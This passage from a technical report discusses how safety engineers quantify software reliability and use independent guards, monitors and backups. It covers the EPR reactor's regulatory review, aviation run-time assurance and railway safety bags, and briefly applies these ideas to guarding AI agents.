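All these formulas need a value for p, and the most direct way to get one is to test the component. If its true probability of failure is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). To be 99% confident that the probability of failure is no worse than p, the engineer needs this chance to be 1% or less, so

n ≥ ln(100) / p ≈ 4.6 / p

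| Claimed probability of failure | Tests without a failure | Time at 1,000 tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 6½ weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 | 15 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.6 million | 12½ years |

If the component fails along the way and the developers repair it, the repair may have introduced a new fault. Littlewood and colleagues describe the conservative course of treating the repaired program as new and restarting the count.

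The tests must also resemble real use. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the engineer has to draw them at random from the situations the system will meet, in the right proportions, and needs a reliable way to judge whether each result was correct. Faster computers have made it much easier to run many simulated tests, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts about the simulation and the judgement of results then limit what anyone can claim. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the test equipment misses failures altogether, running ten times as many tests does not reduce that chance.

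Testing takes too long to confirm the most demanding reliability claims. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait more than a million years on average for it to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

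Butler and Finelli also examine two shortcuts, one of which is to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and extrapolate the trend. They did this with data on six programs, assuming the trend would continue perfectly. Finding just the last bug that had to be removed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

The other shortcut is to combine several moderately reliable programs and assume they fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Suppose the real figure is once in ten million. A hundred-year test would most likely show no joint failures, and the engineers might conclude that the programs were independent when the system was far less reliable than they thought. Tests can reveal that programs fail together too often, but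 no practicable test is long enough to show that joint failures are rare enough to support such a claim of reliability. The same limit applies when an engineer has to estimate the covariance for a component and its guard.

In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief and revises it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no useful belief about a system and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

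t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of another thousand without failure, and an even chance of a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

In a later article, Littlewood and Strigini explain that the limit on what can be claimed depends on the system and on the evidence that someone can feasibly collect. This corrects a common reading of their result, that there is a fixed number beyond which no claim is possible. A shutdown program with a few lines of code and an air traffic control network, for example, should have different limits.

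### What prior confidence adds

An observer who has good reasons to trust a system before testing it can draw a stronger conclusion from the same tests, but most of the confidence has to come from those reasons. In an example by Littlewood and Strigini, an observer who wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours, but can test it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe that before testing begins.

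A developer's track record is weak evidence for such a belief. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system n times out of n, an observer who knew nothing about the method beforehand should put the probability that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 92%, which is far from certainty, and the figure holds only if the new system resembles the old ones and all ten really were as reliable as required.

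Careful analysis of a design provides stronger grounds, because it can show that whole classes of fault are absent. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as evidence that a program may be perfect, not for any particular failure rate. They also regret that nobody systematically records how often a "proved" property turns out to be false, since such records would help assessors decide how much to trust a proof.

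Conservative Bayesian inference is a way of combining confidence of this kind with testing. It is called conservative because the assessor states only how likely the system is to be free of faults, and then assumes the worst about how an imperfect system would behave. Let q be the probability that the system is perfect. If it passes n tests without a failure, the probability that it fails the next one is at most about

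(1 − q) / (q × e × n)

where e is about 2.718. This follows from finding the most awkward failure rate for an imperfect system. If the rate were high, the tests would probably have revealed it, and if it were very low, it would do little harm. The worst case lies in between, at about one failure in n tests.

With q = 0.95 and 1,000 successful tests, the bound is about 0.00002. An observer who initially considered every failure rate equally likely would arrive at about 0.001, which is fifty times higher. With q = 0.5, the bound is 0.00037, and the observer's figure is less than three times as high. The benefit therefore depends heavily on q, and an assessor who overstates q will get a bound that is too low, an error the tests cannot correct.

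Bloomfield and Rushby express the benefit in hours. With 95% confidence that a system has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n likely. Without that confidence, they give only an even chance of n more. Bloomfield and Rushby combine this with what they call bootstrapping. A type of aircraft may need to avoid catastrophic failure for a billion hours in total, but the few aircraft in service in the first year may fly only 100,000 hours. Ten thousand hours of testing can support a claim about that year, and that year's flying can support a claim about the next.

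The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, and points out that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree on both points. They consider bootstrapping ethical if there is independent reason for confidence at the start and the estimated risk is tolerable in every period. Future operating conditions must also resemble past ones, so they require an argument that covers software updates and changes in the system's surroundings. An integrator whose vendor replaces the model behind an agent every few months would have trouble making that argument.

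A more basic obstacle for AI is that, without a good understanding of the model, an integrator can test an agent but has little justification for a high q. A high q is easier to justify for a simple guard, because engineers can analyse all of it.

An integrator can therefore split a claim that would take too many tests to check directly. Showing with 99% confidence that at most one demand in 100,000 ends in harm would take 460,000 demands on the complete system without a failure. Testing the component alone on 4,600 demands without a failure gives 99% confidence that p, its probability of failure per demand, is below 0.001. Suppose analysis of the guard also gives 95% confidence that b, the probability that the guard has a fault, is below 0.01. Multiplying the two bounds gives the target, and adding the two doubts (1% and 5%) leaves 94% confidence in it, provided those doubts include the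 chance of a shared fault. An agent that makes a dangerous error once in a hundred demands would fail such a component test almost immediately. Its error rate would be easy to measure, but b would have to be below 0.001 to meet the same target, so the integrator would need stronger evidence that the guard has no faults.

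## Which arguments did nuclear regulators reject, and what did they accept instead?

The British nuclear regulator had to judge a calculation like these for the EPR, a large pressurised water reactor that the French companies EDF and AREVA proposed to build in Britain. Its designers relied on two computer platforms, one of them a conventional industrial product, and claimed that together they would fail to protect the reactor only once in a billion demands. The regulator objected in 2009. It later accepted both platforms, but with lower reliability claims and a third system that did not depend on computers.

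The regulator was then the Nuclear Directorate of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It became the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) in 2011.

### Two platforms for control and protection

A platform here is a family of computers, networks and basic software on which engineers build particular systems. The EPR has two, according to France's nuclear safety authority, ASN (2012). Siemens's SPPA-T2000 is a "conventional" industrial product, while Teleperm XS was developed specifically for the nuclear industry. The EPR's designers used them for the following systems, among others.

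| Platform | System | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | Protection system | Shut down the reactor and start safety equipment |
| Teleperm XS | Reactor control, surveillance and limitation system | Operate the main reactor controls |
| SPPA-T2000 | Process automation system | Control the plant in normal operation |
| SPPA-T2000 | Process information and control system | Give operators their main screens and controls |
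| SPPA-T2000 | Safety automation system | Provide a second way to shut down the reactor, among other protection functions |

The off-the-shelf platform, SPPA-T2000, therefore ran much of the equipment that might fail and also one of the protections against such failures. If a fault in SPPA-T2000 disturbed the plant and the protection system on Teleperm XS failed to respond, the second way of shutting down the reactor would depend on the platform that had caused the disturbance.

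Teleperm XS had a similar overlap, because it ran both the main reactor controls and the protection system. HSE asked EDF and AREVA to explain why a failure of both at once was not a concern.

### A claim of one in a billion

EDF and AREVA claimed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁵ for the common processing parts of Teleperm XS and 10⁻⁴ for SPPA-T2000. Multiplying the two gives 10⁻⁹.

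HSE set out its objections on 16 April 2009 in a letter to the companies, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002*. It expected both claims to be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". International standards and guidance put the normal limit for a computer-based safety system at 10⁻⁴, and the expert group that advised the French regulator had adopted the same limit. The claim for Teleperm XS was ten times more demanding than that. The claim for SPPA-T2000 was at the limit for systems of the highest safety class, although it belonged to a lower class.

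HSE compared the EPR with Sizewell B, Britain's newest operating nuclear power station. Sizewell B has a computerised primary protection system and a secondary one built from simple hardware. The primary system had a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁴ on its own, and the two together had a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁷ for the most frequent faults. The EPR's designers claimed protection a hundred times better than that from two computer systems. As far as HSE knew, one of those systems, SPPA-T2000, had not been developed to the nuclear standards for protection systems.

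When the claimed probability is this low, even a very small shared weakness would undermine the multiplication. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that a single fault disabled both platforms, the true probability of losing both would be about a thousand times higher than claimed.

EDF and AREVA had also estimated the plant's risk using lower, more credible figures for the reliability of its computers. The result came close to or exceeded HSE's Basic Safety Levels, the benchmarks HSE used to judge whether risks were too high. Lowering the reliability claims was therefore not enough, and the companies had to change the design.

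In November 2009, HSE's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* also found that the safety report rarely referred directly to evidence for its arguments. The companies had revised the report in June, mainly by adding lists of references to each sub-chapter, but HSE's technical contractor saw no significant improvement in the arguments.

### Connections that could defeat the protection

HSE also objected to how the systems were connected. Nuclear engineers classify systems by their importance to safety, with Class 1 the highest. In Britain, a safety system may normally send information online to lower-class systems but not receive any from them. The EPR's design allowed lower-class systems to write to higher-class ones. The messages included permissives, which enable or disable a protective function according to the state of the plant, and possibly vetoes and resets.

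A guard can be free of bugs and still fail to act because the system it guards against has signalled that no action is needed. If communication runs only from the protection system to the control system, a faulty control system can still disturb the plant, but it cannot send a message that switches off the protection.

HSE judged the design too complex, with many connections between the platforms. The same company had originally developed both platforms, so they might share components, methods or mistakes. HSE's contractor found too little evidence that the two were diverse, meaning different enough that one fault would be unlikely to defeat both.

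The control room also had no Class 1 displays or manual controls, and operators appeared to depend on a Class 3 system to shut down the reactor by hand. EDF and AREVA argued that the operators' main workstations could have a low safety class because a better-qualified panel was available as a backup. HSE thought that an important function should come from equipment of the right class that was already in operation, not from a backup that took over after the first system failed.

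HSE warned that these concerns might prevent approval of the design, and suggested that a hardware backup might resolve them. Olkiluoto 3, the EPR then under construction in Finland, already had one in its design. British regulators expect safety improvements that are "reasonably practicable", and EDF and AREVA would have found it hard to argue that a backup was impracticable when another EPR's design included one.

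### The joint statement

Regulators in Finland and France shared Britain's concerns. According to AREVA, as reported by Nuclear Engineering International, the Finnish regulator STUK had first raised questions in December 2008. On 15 October 2009 the French regulator ASN told EDF that it could not confirm that SPPA-T2000 was safe, and asked the company to provide more justification and examine a different design.

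On 2 November the three regulators published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009). They agreed that the EPR's original design did not comply with the principle of independence, under which a safety system should not fail together with the control system whose failure it protects against. The two systems in the EPR had a very high degree of complex interconnection.

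Because the statement contains no reliability figures, the regulators could agree on what was wrong without first agreeing on how to calculate the probability of a joint failure. They expected the solutions in the three countries to be similar, though not necessarily identical, and said all of them would achieve equivalent high levels of safety.

AREVA replied that nobody had questioned the reactor's safety, and that such dialogue was a normal part of certification. The second point is fair, since the regulators were reviewing a design rather than responding to an accident. But the companies later changed that design.

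### Britain accepts a backup without computers

In Britain, EDF and AREVA agreed to allow only one-way network communication from the protection system to lower-class systems, with any exceptions justified individually. They also agreed to provide Class 1 displays and manual controls, and a Non-Computerised Safety System to take over if both computer platforms were lost. ONR's *Step 4 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2011) records the new reliability claims.

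| System | Original pfd | Revised pfd |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| SPPA-T2000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-computerised backup | Not in the design | 10⁻³ |
| All systems multiplied together | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

The product is the same as before, but it rests on more modest claims. The two computer platforms together now account for 10⁻⁶, and the backup for the remaining 10⁻³. Even with no credit for SPPA-T2000, Teleperm XS and the backup would still come to 10⁻⁷, the figure for Sizewell B.

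The lower claims also require less evidence. At 99% confidence, the number of failure-free tests needed drops from about 460,000 to 46,000 for Teleperm XS, and from 46,000 to 460 for SPPA-T2000. The reduction is proportionally larger for SPPA-T2000, where the evidence was weakest. Adding a guard of a different kind reduced what the designers had to prove about the off-the-shelf platform.

The backup has four separate divisions and acts automatically when at least two of them signal for action. This keeps a single failed division from preventing a shutdown or a single false signal from causing one. After the first 30 minutes, operators can also act using manual controls wired directly to the switchgear.

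In its *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), ONR concluded that the companies' submissions supported multiplying the reliability claims for the three systems. By then the companies had submitted separate work on reliability, independence and diversity. Because the detailed designs were unfinished, ONR also required the future operator to complete these demonstrations.

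### Weaknesses that the new design still shared

Adding a third system did not by itself make all three independent, because they still shared equipment. ONR noticed in 2011 that the protection system, the safety automation system and the new backup all received sensor signals through the same processing equipment, some of which used computers. One fault there could send wrong signals to all three. The systems also shared a set of modules that selected which system's commands should reach a pump or valve. The companies proposed to use different kinds of equipment for both tasks.

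Their own analysis of the platforms then confirmed part of the earlier suspicion. Teleperm XS and a newer version of SPPA-T2000 contained some of the same hardware and software components. EDF and AREVA committed to replacing certain firmware in Teleperm XS and a network chip in SPPA-T2000, and to no longer using another chip in SPPA-T2000. An assessor who had compared only the platforms' names and functions could easily have missed this overlap.

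They were examining a newer version because parts of the old one were becoming obsolete before Britain had built the reactor. This is a common problem with off-the-shelf products. Suppliers may replace a product long before the system that uses it is retired, and evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next.

The backup also had no record of use, because its platform, UNICORN, was a new design made specifically for the British reactor at Hinkley Point C. In 2013 reliability data existed only for earlier modules that would need further development. Although avoiding computers made the backup easier to analyse, ONR could not assume that it would achieve a pfd of 10⁻³.

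### France moves functions to the nuclear platform

France chose a different remedy for its own EPR, Flamanville 3. EDF duplicated some of SPPA-T2000's protection functions on Teleperm XS to keep them available if SPPA-T2000 failed during certain accidents. ASN accepted this in April 2012, after reviews by its technical support organisation and an expert committee, and lifted its reservations about the overall design. It still planned to examine the details before the reactor could start.

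The French solution directly addresses doubts about the off-the-shelf platform and avoids developing and maintaining a new kind of backup. But it increases reliance on Teleperm XS. If a fault disabled that whole platform, the protection system and the duplicated functions would both fail, leaving only the functions on SPPA-T2000. Britain's backup is meant to work even if both platforms fail, so it is the stronger defence against a common-cause failure of the computers.

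It is hard to tell how much safer this makes the British design as a whole, because ASN's announcement contains no failure probabilities to compare with the British ones. The regulators had promised equivalent levels of safety, but the published decisions include no calculation that shows this.

Regulators from China, Finland, France, Sweden and Britain later compared their experience in MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020). MDEP, the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, is a forum for regulators that review new reactors. None of the five had found significant problems with Teleperm XS itself, and every EPR had some form of backup. The designs differed partly because of national rules and partly because of customers' and designers' preferences.

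The same regulators warned that another backup does not always improve safety. In their experience, common-cause faults in safety systems come mainly from incorrect maintenance or calibration rather than design errors. An extra system adds maintenance and calibration work, and a technician who misunderstands a procedure may make the same mistake on several systems. This is a good reason to keep a backup small, but a backup is still needed where a single software fault could defeat everything else.

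### The reactors since these decisions

Olkiluoto 3 began regular production in 2023, and Flamanville 3 was connected to the French grid in December 2024. Hinkley Point C is still under construction, and its first reactor is expected to start generating in 2030, according to IET's *Hinkley Point C faces further delays as costs continue to mount*.

The British arrangement has not yet protected an operating reactor. In September 2024, inspectors examined how engineers were dealing with problems from earlier tests of the non-computerised backup before a new round of testing. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2024) explains that the inspectors chose to examine the backup partly because its platform was the first of its kind. The design still includes SPPA-T2000, and ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) describes an inspector's review of how the builders would trace that system's requirements through commissioning.

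Some of the evidence for the revised claims is due only shortly before the reactor runs at power. A list that ONR released in 2022 includes 50,000 tests of the protection system, of which 48,000 must be statistical, just above the number needed to support a pfd of 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence. The operator must also resolve a doubt that ASN raised about the quality of the test records from SPPA-T2000's original development.

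### The limits in current British guidance

ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023) guides inspectors who assess such claims. Without a sufficiently robust justification, they should accept a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of no better than about 0.3, or about three failures in ten demands, for a system that depends on software. With evidence, the claims they can accept depend on the system's class.

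| Class | Claim that ONR initially considers acceptable | Best claim if the evidence meets all criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR bases the overall limit of one in 10,000 on current techniques, and accepts that better software engineering might one day justify a lower probability of failure. The limit is a judgement about what people can show, so a particular program may well be more reliable than its owner is allowed to claim.

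Inspectors should also be wary of operators combining several modest reliability claims into a strong one. Suppose an operator has three ordinary control systems that might each stop an accident from developing, and claims a pfd of 0.1 for each. Multiplying them gives 0.001, which looks like the performance of a serious safety system. ONR expects a combined claim no better than about 0.1 here, because a shared software fault is difficult to rule out. If the operator needs a lower pfd, inspectors should consider treating those systems as safety systems and asking for the corresponding evidence.

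According to the guide, whether the pfds claimed for two complex computer systems can be multiplied is an "open question" despite much research. If a safety function needs a pfd below 10⁻⁴ to prevent a large release of radioactive material, ONR normally expects one of the systems to use simple hardware. The guide cites Sizewell B as the precedent and gives the same total pfd as the 2009 letter, 10⁻⁷. It typically attributes 10⁻³ to the primary system and 10⁻⁴ to the secondary one, whereas the letter gave the computerised primary system 10⁻⁴.

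ONR prefers hardware, but it may accept two different computer systems if the operator examines every factor that could make them fail together, follows precedents and research, and obtains an independent assessment. It also treats chips configured with a hardware description language as software, because designing them is similarly complex. A designer therefore cannot avoid the rules for software by moving a program's logic onto such a chip.

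Inspectors should also reject any claim that a system's self-checks find 100% of its faults, because nobody could justify high confidence in that figure for a complex system.

ONR scheduled the guide's next major review for December 2026. A research project for ONR has reviewed 52 documents on how nuclear and other high-risk industries give credit for software reliability, and aims to suggest improvements.

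### Britain's two-legged test

An operator must examine a computer system even if it has a backup. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a safety case with two "legs", one about how the developers made the system and the other about what independent specialists find when they examine it.

The first leg is *production excellence*. The developers have to show that they followed suitable standards, managed quality properly and tested every function. People who did not specify or design the system should check it before installation, and further tests should show that it works correctly with the plant. The operator has to compensate for any gap in this leg with work that addresses that specific weakness. For example, if the records do not link each requirement to a part of the design, the manufacturer may be able to reconstruct the links from its existing documents.

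The second leg is *independent confidence building*. A team independent of the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods from the supplier's. The team may analyse the source code, check that the compiled program matches it, and run statistical tests. This leg can reveal mistakes that a good development process missed. A product that passes a limited set of tests may still contain faults, so the first leg is needed too.

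Strong evidence on one leg can reduce what ONR expects from the other, but both must be sound. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to correct them, investigate why the development process let them through, look for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

Statistical testing can support a figure for the probability of failure on demand (pfd), but only if the tests are representative, the assessors can judge the results reliably, and each test begins with the system in the same state. Supporting a pfd of 10⁻⁴ takes about 7,000 tests without a failure at 50% confidence and about 46,000 at 99%. The lower confidence may be acceptable in a best-estimate model of the plant's risk, but not as the main justification for the safety system. The method does not apply to systems that run continuously instead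 of responding to separate demands.

### Smart devices

The two-legged test is harder to apply to small off-the-shelf products such as smart devices. A smart device is an instrument or component, like a pressure sensor or relay, with a built-in microprocessor or programmed chip. Its buyer can usually change a few settings but cannot add functions or modify existing ones. Older versions were often purely electromechanical, so a plant may acquire new software just by replacing a worn-out part.

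Manufacturers usually develop these devices for general industry, not to nuclear standards. In Britain, assessors usually compare the development process with IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems that defines levels of increasing rigour. The guide contains an example of how the checks might increase with the device's safety class.

| Class | Development should meet | Examples of independent checks |
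|---|---|---|
| 3 | Level 1 | Tests of the device, maintenance records, reliable data on earlier use, the manufacturer's record and an analysis of hardware failures |
| 2 | Level 2 | The Class 3 checks, plus analysis and review of the source code and supported certification by an independent body |
| 1 | Level 3 | The Class 2 checks, plus statistical testing, an independent safety assessment and a review of development tools |

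Access to source code is often the main obstacle, because manufacturers treat the code as a trade secret. ONR expects operators to make reasonable efforts to obtain it for every class. If those efforts fail, other checks, such as additional testing, may be enough for Class 3. For Class 2, statistical testing may help compensate for the missing code. For Class 1, ONR treats rigorous source code analysis as established good practice, so a buyer who has only the finished product would struggle to make a case. Earlier use and a good reputation can support approval, but they count for less as the device becomes more important to safety.

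Operators must also show that device functions they do not need cannot interfere with the safety function, or assess them as rigorously as safety functions. General approval of the device is not sufficient either, because a sensor that works well in one place may be exposed to different temperatures, signals or demands in another.

Smart devices are simpler than most computer systems, and international standards and company procedures now exist for approving them. Even so, Rousse (2025), in *COTS computer-based devices*, describes approval as an ongoing and important challenge for British nuclear operators.

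### Commercial-grade dedication in the United States

The United States has a comparable route called commercial-grade dedication. Suppliers there normally make nuclear safety equipment under a quality assurance programme that meets federal requirements. Dedication lets an operator use an ordinary commercial product instead, if the operator or another qualified organisation can provide reasonable assurance that the product will perform its safety function. The rules are in Part 21 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations.

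The organisation first determines what the product has to do for safety and how it could fail. From this it identifies the *critical characteristics*, the properties that must be right for the product to do its job. For a pressure switch, these might include the pressure at which it operates, its response time and its ability to withstand an earthquake. The organisation then verifies each one by some combination of four methods:

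- testing and inspecting the delivered product;
- surveying the supplier's quality controls;
- observing or inspecting the work at the manufacturer's premises;
- examining the product's and supplier's performance record.

Testing may show whether a switch operates at the right pressure, but it cannot reveal every fault in the switch's software. The critical characteristics of digital products therefore also include *dependability*, which covers matters such as the quality of the development process and how the product handles errors. As in Britain, the organisation usually needs the supplier's cooperation to assess dependability.

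A product that passes dedication counts as equivalent, for its safety function, to one made under a nuclear quality programme, but dedication does not produce a probability of failure. The operator still needs a separate argument about what happens if the software fails, especially if several safety systems use the same product. The approval also depends on the supplier continuing to deliver the product that the organisation examined. If a later version contains different software, someone has to determine whether the change affects any critical characteristic before the plant can rely on the new version.

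## What have aviation, rail, medical and industrial safety rules accepted?

British nuclear inspectors examine an off-the-shelf system closely even when a separate system backs it up. By contrast, aviation and medical rules let developers, under some conditions, hold a component to a lower standard if it has a good enough guard, but the guard must then meet the standard that the component would otherwise have had to meet.

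### Aviation: turning a malfunction into a loss

Developers of aircraft software generally follow a standard called DO-178C. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* explains that the standard has five assurance levels, which depend on the consequences of a software failure. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software that has no effect on safety. Higher levels require more rigorous development and testing.

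Safety rules treat monitors differently depending on how a function fails. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* distinguishes the loss of a function from malfunction and unintended function. An autopilot that switches itself off has lost its function, while one that pushes the nose down near the ground has malfunctioned. With an alert pilot at the controls, the loss may be a minor nuisance, but the malfunction could destroy the aircraft.

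Suppose a monitor detects such malfunctions and disconnects the autopilot in time. Under DO-178C, the developers may then build the autopilot to the level that suits its loss, if three conditions hold:

- they build the monitor to the level that suits the worst malfunction, in this case level A;
- they show that the monitor will detect the faults it is meant to detect, in all the conditions where it has to;
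- no single failure can both cause the hazard and disable the monitor or the mechanism that disconnects the autopilot.

This helps only when losing the function is less serious than a malfunction. If pilots can steer an aircraft only through a computer, losing that computer is also catastrophic, so a monitor that can only switch it off does not qualify for a reduction.

### Run-time assurance

A monitor can protect such a function if it has a backup to switch to. The Simplex architecture, for example, keeps a simple, trusted controller in reserve. Seto and colleagues proposed it in 1998 to let engineers safely upgrade a control system while it was running. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace how researchers later applied the idea to aircraft and called it run-time assurance.

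The standards organisation ASTM International published a practice for run-time assurance in 2017. That edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), dealt only with the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The revision, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), may also suit some aspects of crewed aircraft and ground equipment. The untrusted component, or "complex function", can be anything that its developers did not build to accepted aerospace practice, including off-the-shelf products and machine learning. Four trusted parts surround it:

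- an input manager, which checks data before the other trusted parts use it;
- a safety monitor, which detects misbehaviour;
- a switch, which determines whose commands reach the aircraft;
- one or more recovery functions, which supply safe commands when the complex function does not.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who include a software specialist from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and an engineer from Boeing, describe what this approach requires. The developer first determines the assurance level that the complex function's task calls for, and all the trusted parts must then meet that level. The recovery function may perform less well than the component it replaces, but it must work safely wherever that component operates.

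The monitor also has to switch early enough. ASTM therefore distinguishes the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from a trigger threshold inside them. Suppose a drone must stay at least 50 metres above the ground and is descending at speed v. If detection and switching take t seconds, and the recovery function can slow the descent at a constant rate a, the drone will lose

vt + v²/2a

metres before it levels out. At 8 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds and a = 4 metres per second squared, this is 12 metres, so the threshold must be at least 62 metres. At 16 metres per second, the drone loses 40 metres and the threshold rises to 90. A fixed threshold of 90 metres would interrupt many harmless slow descents. The practice also allows a threshold that changes during flight, but recalculating it continually can be imprecise, so the developer may have to add a safety margin.

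ASTM uses the word "coverage" for a set of operating conditions, not for a probability. Let M be the conditions in which at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour, and R those in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The system's coverage is

M ∩ R

which means the conditions that belong to both sets. If the monitor needs a satellite signal and the recovery function cannot cope with strong wind, the drone may fly only with a signal and in moderate wind. To use it elsewhere, the developer has to add another monitor or recovery function.

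This makes it clear where the guard should work, but not how often it will fail there. The practice sets no minimum detection probability. Confidence depends instead on how rigorously developers build and verify the trusted parts. The practice treats false alarms less strictly than missed errors. Keeping the aircraft within its bounds is mandatory, while setting the threshold to give an acceptable false alarm rate is only recommended.

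The F-16 fighter has a guard of this kind, which keeps it from flying into the ground. The untrusted component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or incapacitated. When impact is imminent, an autopilot takes control, pulls the aircraft away from the terrain, and then returns control to the pilot. ASTM notes that a pilot's licence is a form of pedigree but does not fully address the ways people fail.

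A guard like this also lets developers change the complex function after certification with little further approval work, because the safety argument depends on the parts that stay the same. ASTM still advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a poor design, and a component that misbehaves often would keep triggering the recovery function. Developers can claim partial credit for checks the component has already passed, according to research that Nagarajan and colleagues cite.

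### Machine learning in aircraft

In 2021, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions. The ASTM practice includes a worked example from Mike Vukas, the FAA specialist, of an autopilot that uses machine learning to improve as it flies. If the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a monitor switches control to a conventional recovery function. The pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The example shows how such a design might work, but its inclusion in an industry standard does not mean the FAA has approved it.

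Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that any surprises left in a learned component will not affect safety if the surrounding architecture limits the aircraft to safe behaviour, which engineers would ideally prove mathematically. The argument works well for limits that conventional instruments can check, such as the geofence in Bloomfield and Rushby's example. It is much weaker if the monitor also needs machine learning to detect the hazard.

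In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to assure the data and the learning process. If too much risk remains, they can add a guard, such as a monitor with a conventional backup. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the FAA favours an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses. Neither agency promises in these documents to approve a learned component merely because it has a guard.

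### Rail: the safety bag

Railways have a simpler safe state than aircraft, because signals can turn red and trains can stop. This suits a guard called a safety bag, one of the techniques in the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61508. IEC (2000) describes it as an external monitor that runs on an independent computer and is built to a different specification from the main computer's. It ensures that the main computer performs "safe, not necessarily correct, actions". If the system approaches a dangerous state, the safety bag or the main computer has to bring it back to a safe one.

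The best-known example is Elektra, an electronic interlocking from Alcatel Austria. An interlocking controls points and signals so that trains cannot receive conflicting routes. Alcatel began developing Elektra in 1985 and put the first system into operation in 1989. By 1995, about 15 were in use (Kantz and Koza, 1995, *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system*).

Elektra has two channels with different software. The main channel computes how to set a route and issues the commands. The other channel, the safety bag, checks those commands against safety rules. For example, a signal may not show green if another train occupies the route. If a software fault makes the main channel issue a command to turn the signal green anyway, the safety bag can block it without computing the best route. The safety bag doesn't need to prevent a signal from staying red too long, since this delays trains but doesn't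 endanger them.

Each channel also runs on three computers at once, so a single hardware failure need not stop traffic. Kantz and Koza attribute the system's high availability to this triplication and to its ability to recover failed parts while running. Triplication does not protect against programming mistakes, because all three computers run the same program. A second program helps with those mistakes, but it would do little for punctuality if every hardware failure stopped the trains.

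Austria's railway later used Elektra for large installations. According to Progressive Railroading's *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system* (2002), Alcatel delivered one with 188 points for the marshalling yard at Wels in January 2002 and called it the largest electronic interlocking operating in the country. This is good evidence that a railway will accept a safety bag in service, but it does not show how many dangerous commands the safety bag stopped. Like other guards, the safety bag also depends on correct information, in this case about which sections of track are occupied.

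Elektra's safety bag was an expert system, a form of AI that applies rules written by people and is very different from a neural network. IEC's reference for the safety bag technique is a conference paper called "Using AI Techniques to Improve Software Safety". Yet IEC recommends against "artificial intelligence fault correction", in which an AI system would help to correct faults during operation. A faulty correction can send a train somewhere dangerous, while a faulty veto usually leaves it waiting. For similar reasons, IEC advises that safety systems should normally discard corrupted data instead of trying to repair it.

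IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) revised the catalogue of techniques to use the term "diverse monitor" and to distinguish a monitor on its own computer from one that shares a computer with the function it checks. For the most critical systems, the standard highly recommends the separate computer and makes no recommendation about the shared one.

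The rail software standard, EN 50128, also recommends the safety bag. CENELEC's *EN 50128:2011* (2011) covers operating systems, tools and firmware as well as the application. In the edition published by the Slovenian standards body, SIST (2024), its successor, EN 50716, applies in full to an existing system only after a major modification, so older approvals can remain relevant for a long time.

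Newer interlockings also run on off-the-shelf computers. Austria's railway and Siemens put one into operation at Achau station in 2020. Global Railway Review's *ÖBB and Siemens Mobility first digital interlocking architecture in operation* (2020) describes it as the first interlocking on off-the-shelf hardware to be approved at safety integrity level (SIL) 4, the highest of the four levels in IEC 61508. It runs several copies of the safety application in parallel, which can reveal errors that the hardware introduces.

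When programs share a computer, an inspector also can no longer see that they are physically separate. Ansar and Wissmann explain that the safety argument for such designs moves from physical separation to properties of the platform, such as whether it isolates programs from each other and runs them with predictable timing.

### Industry: the British SOUP studies

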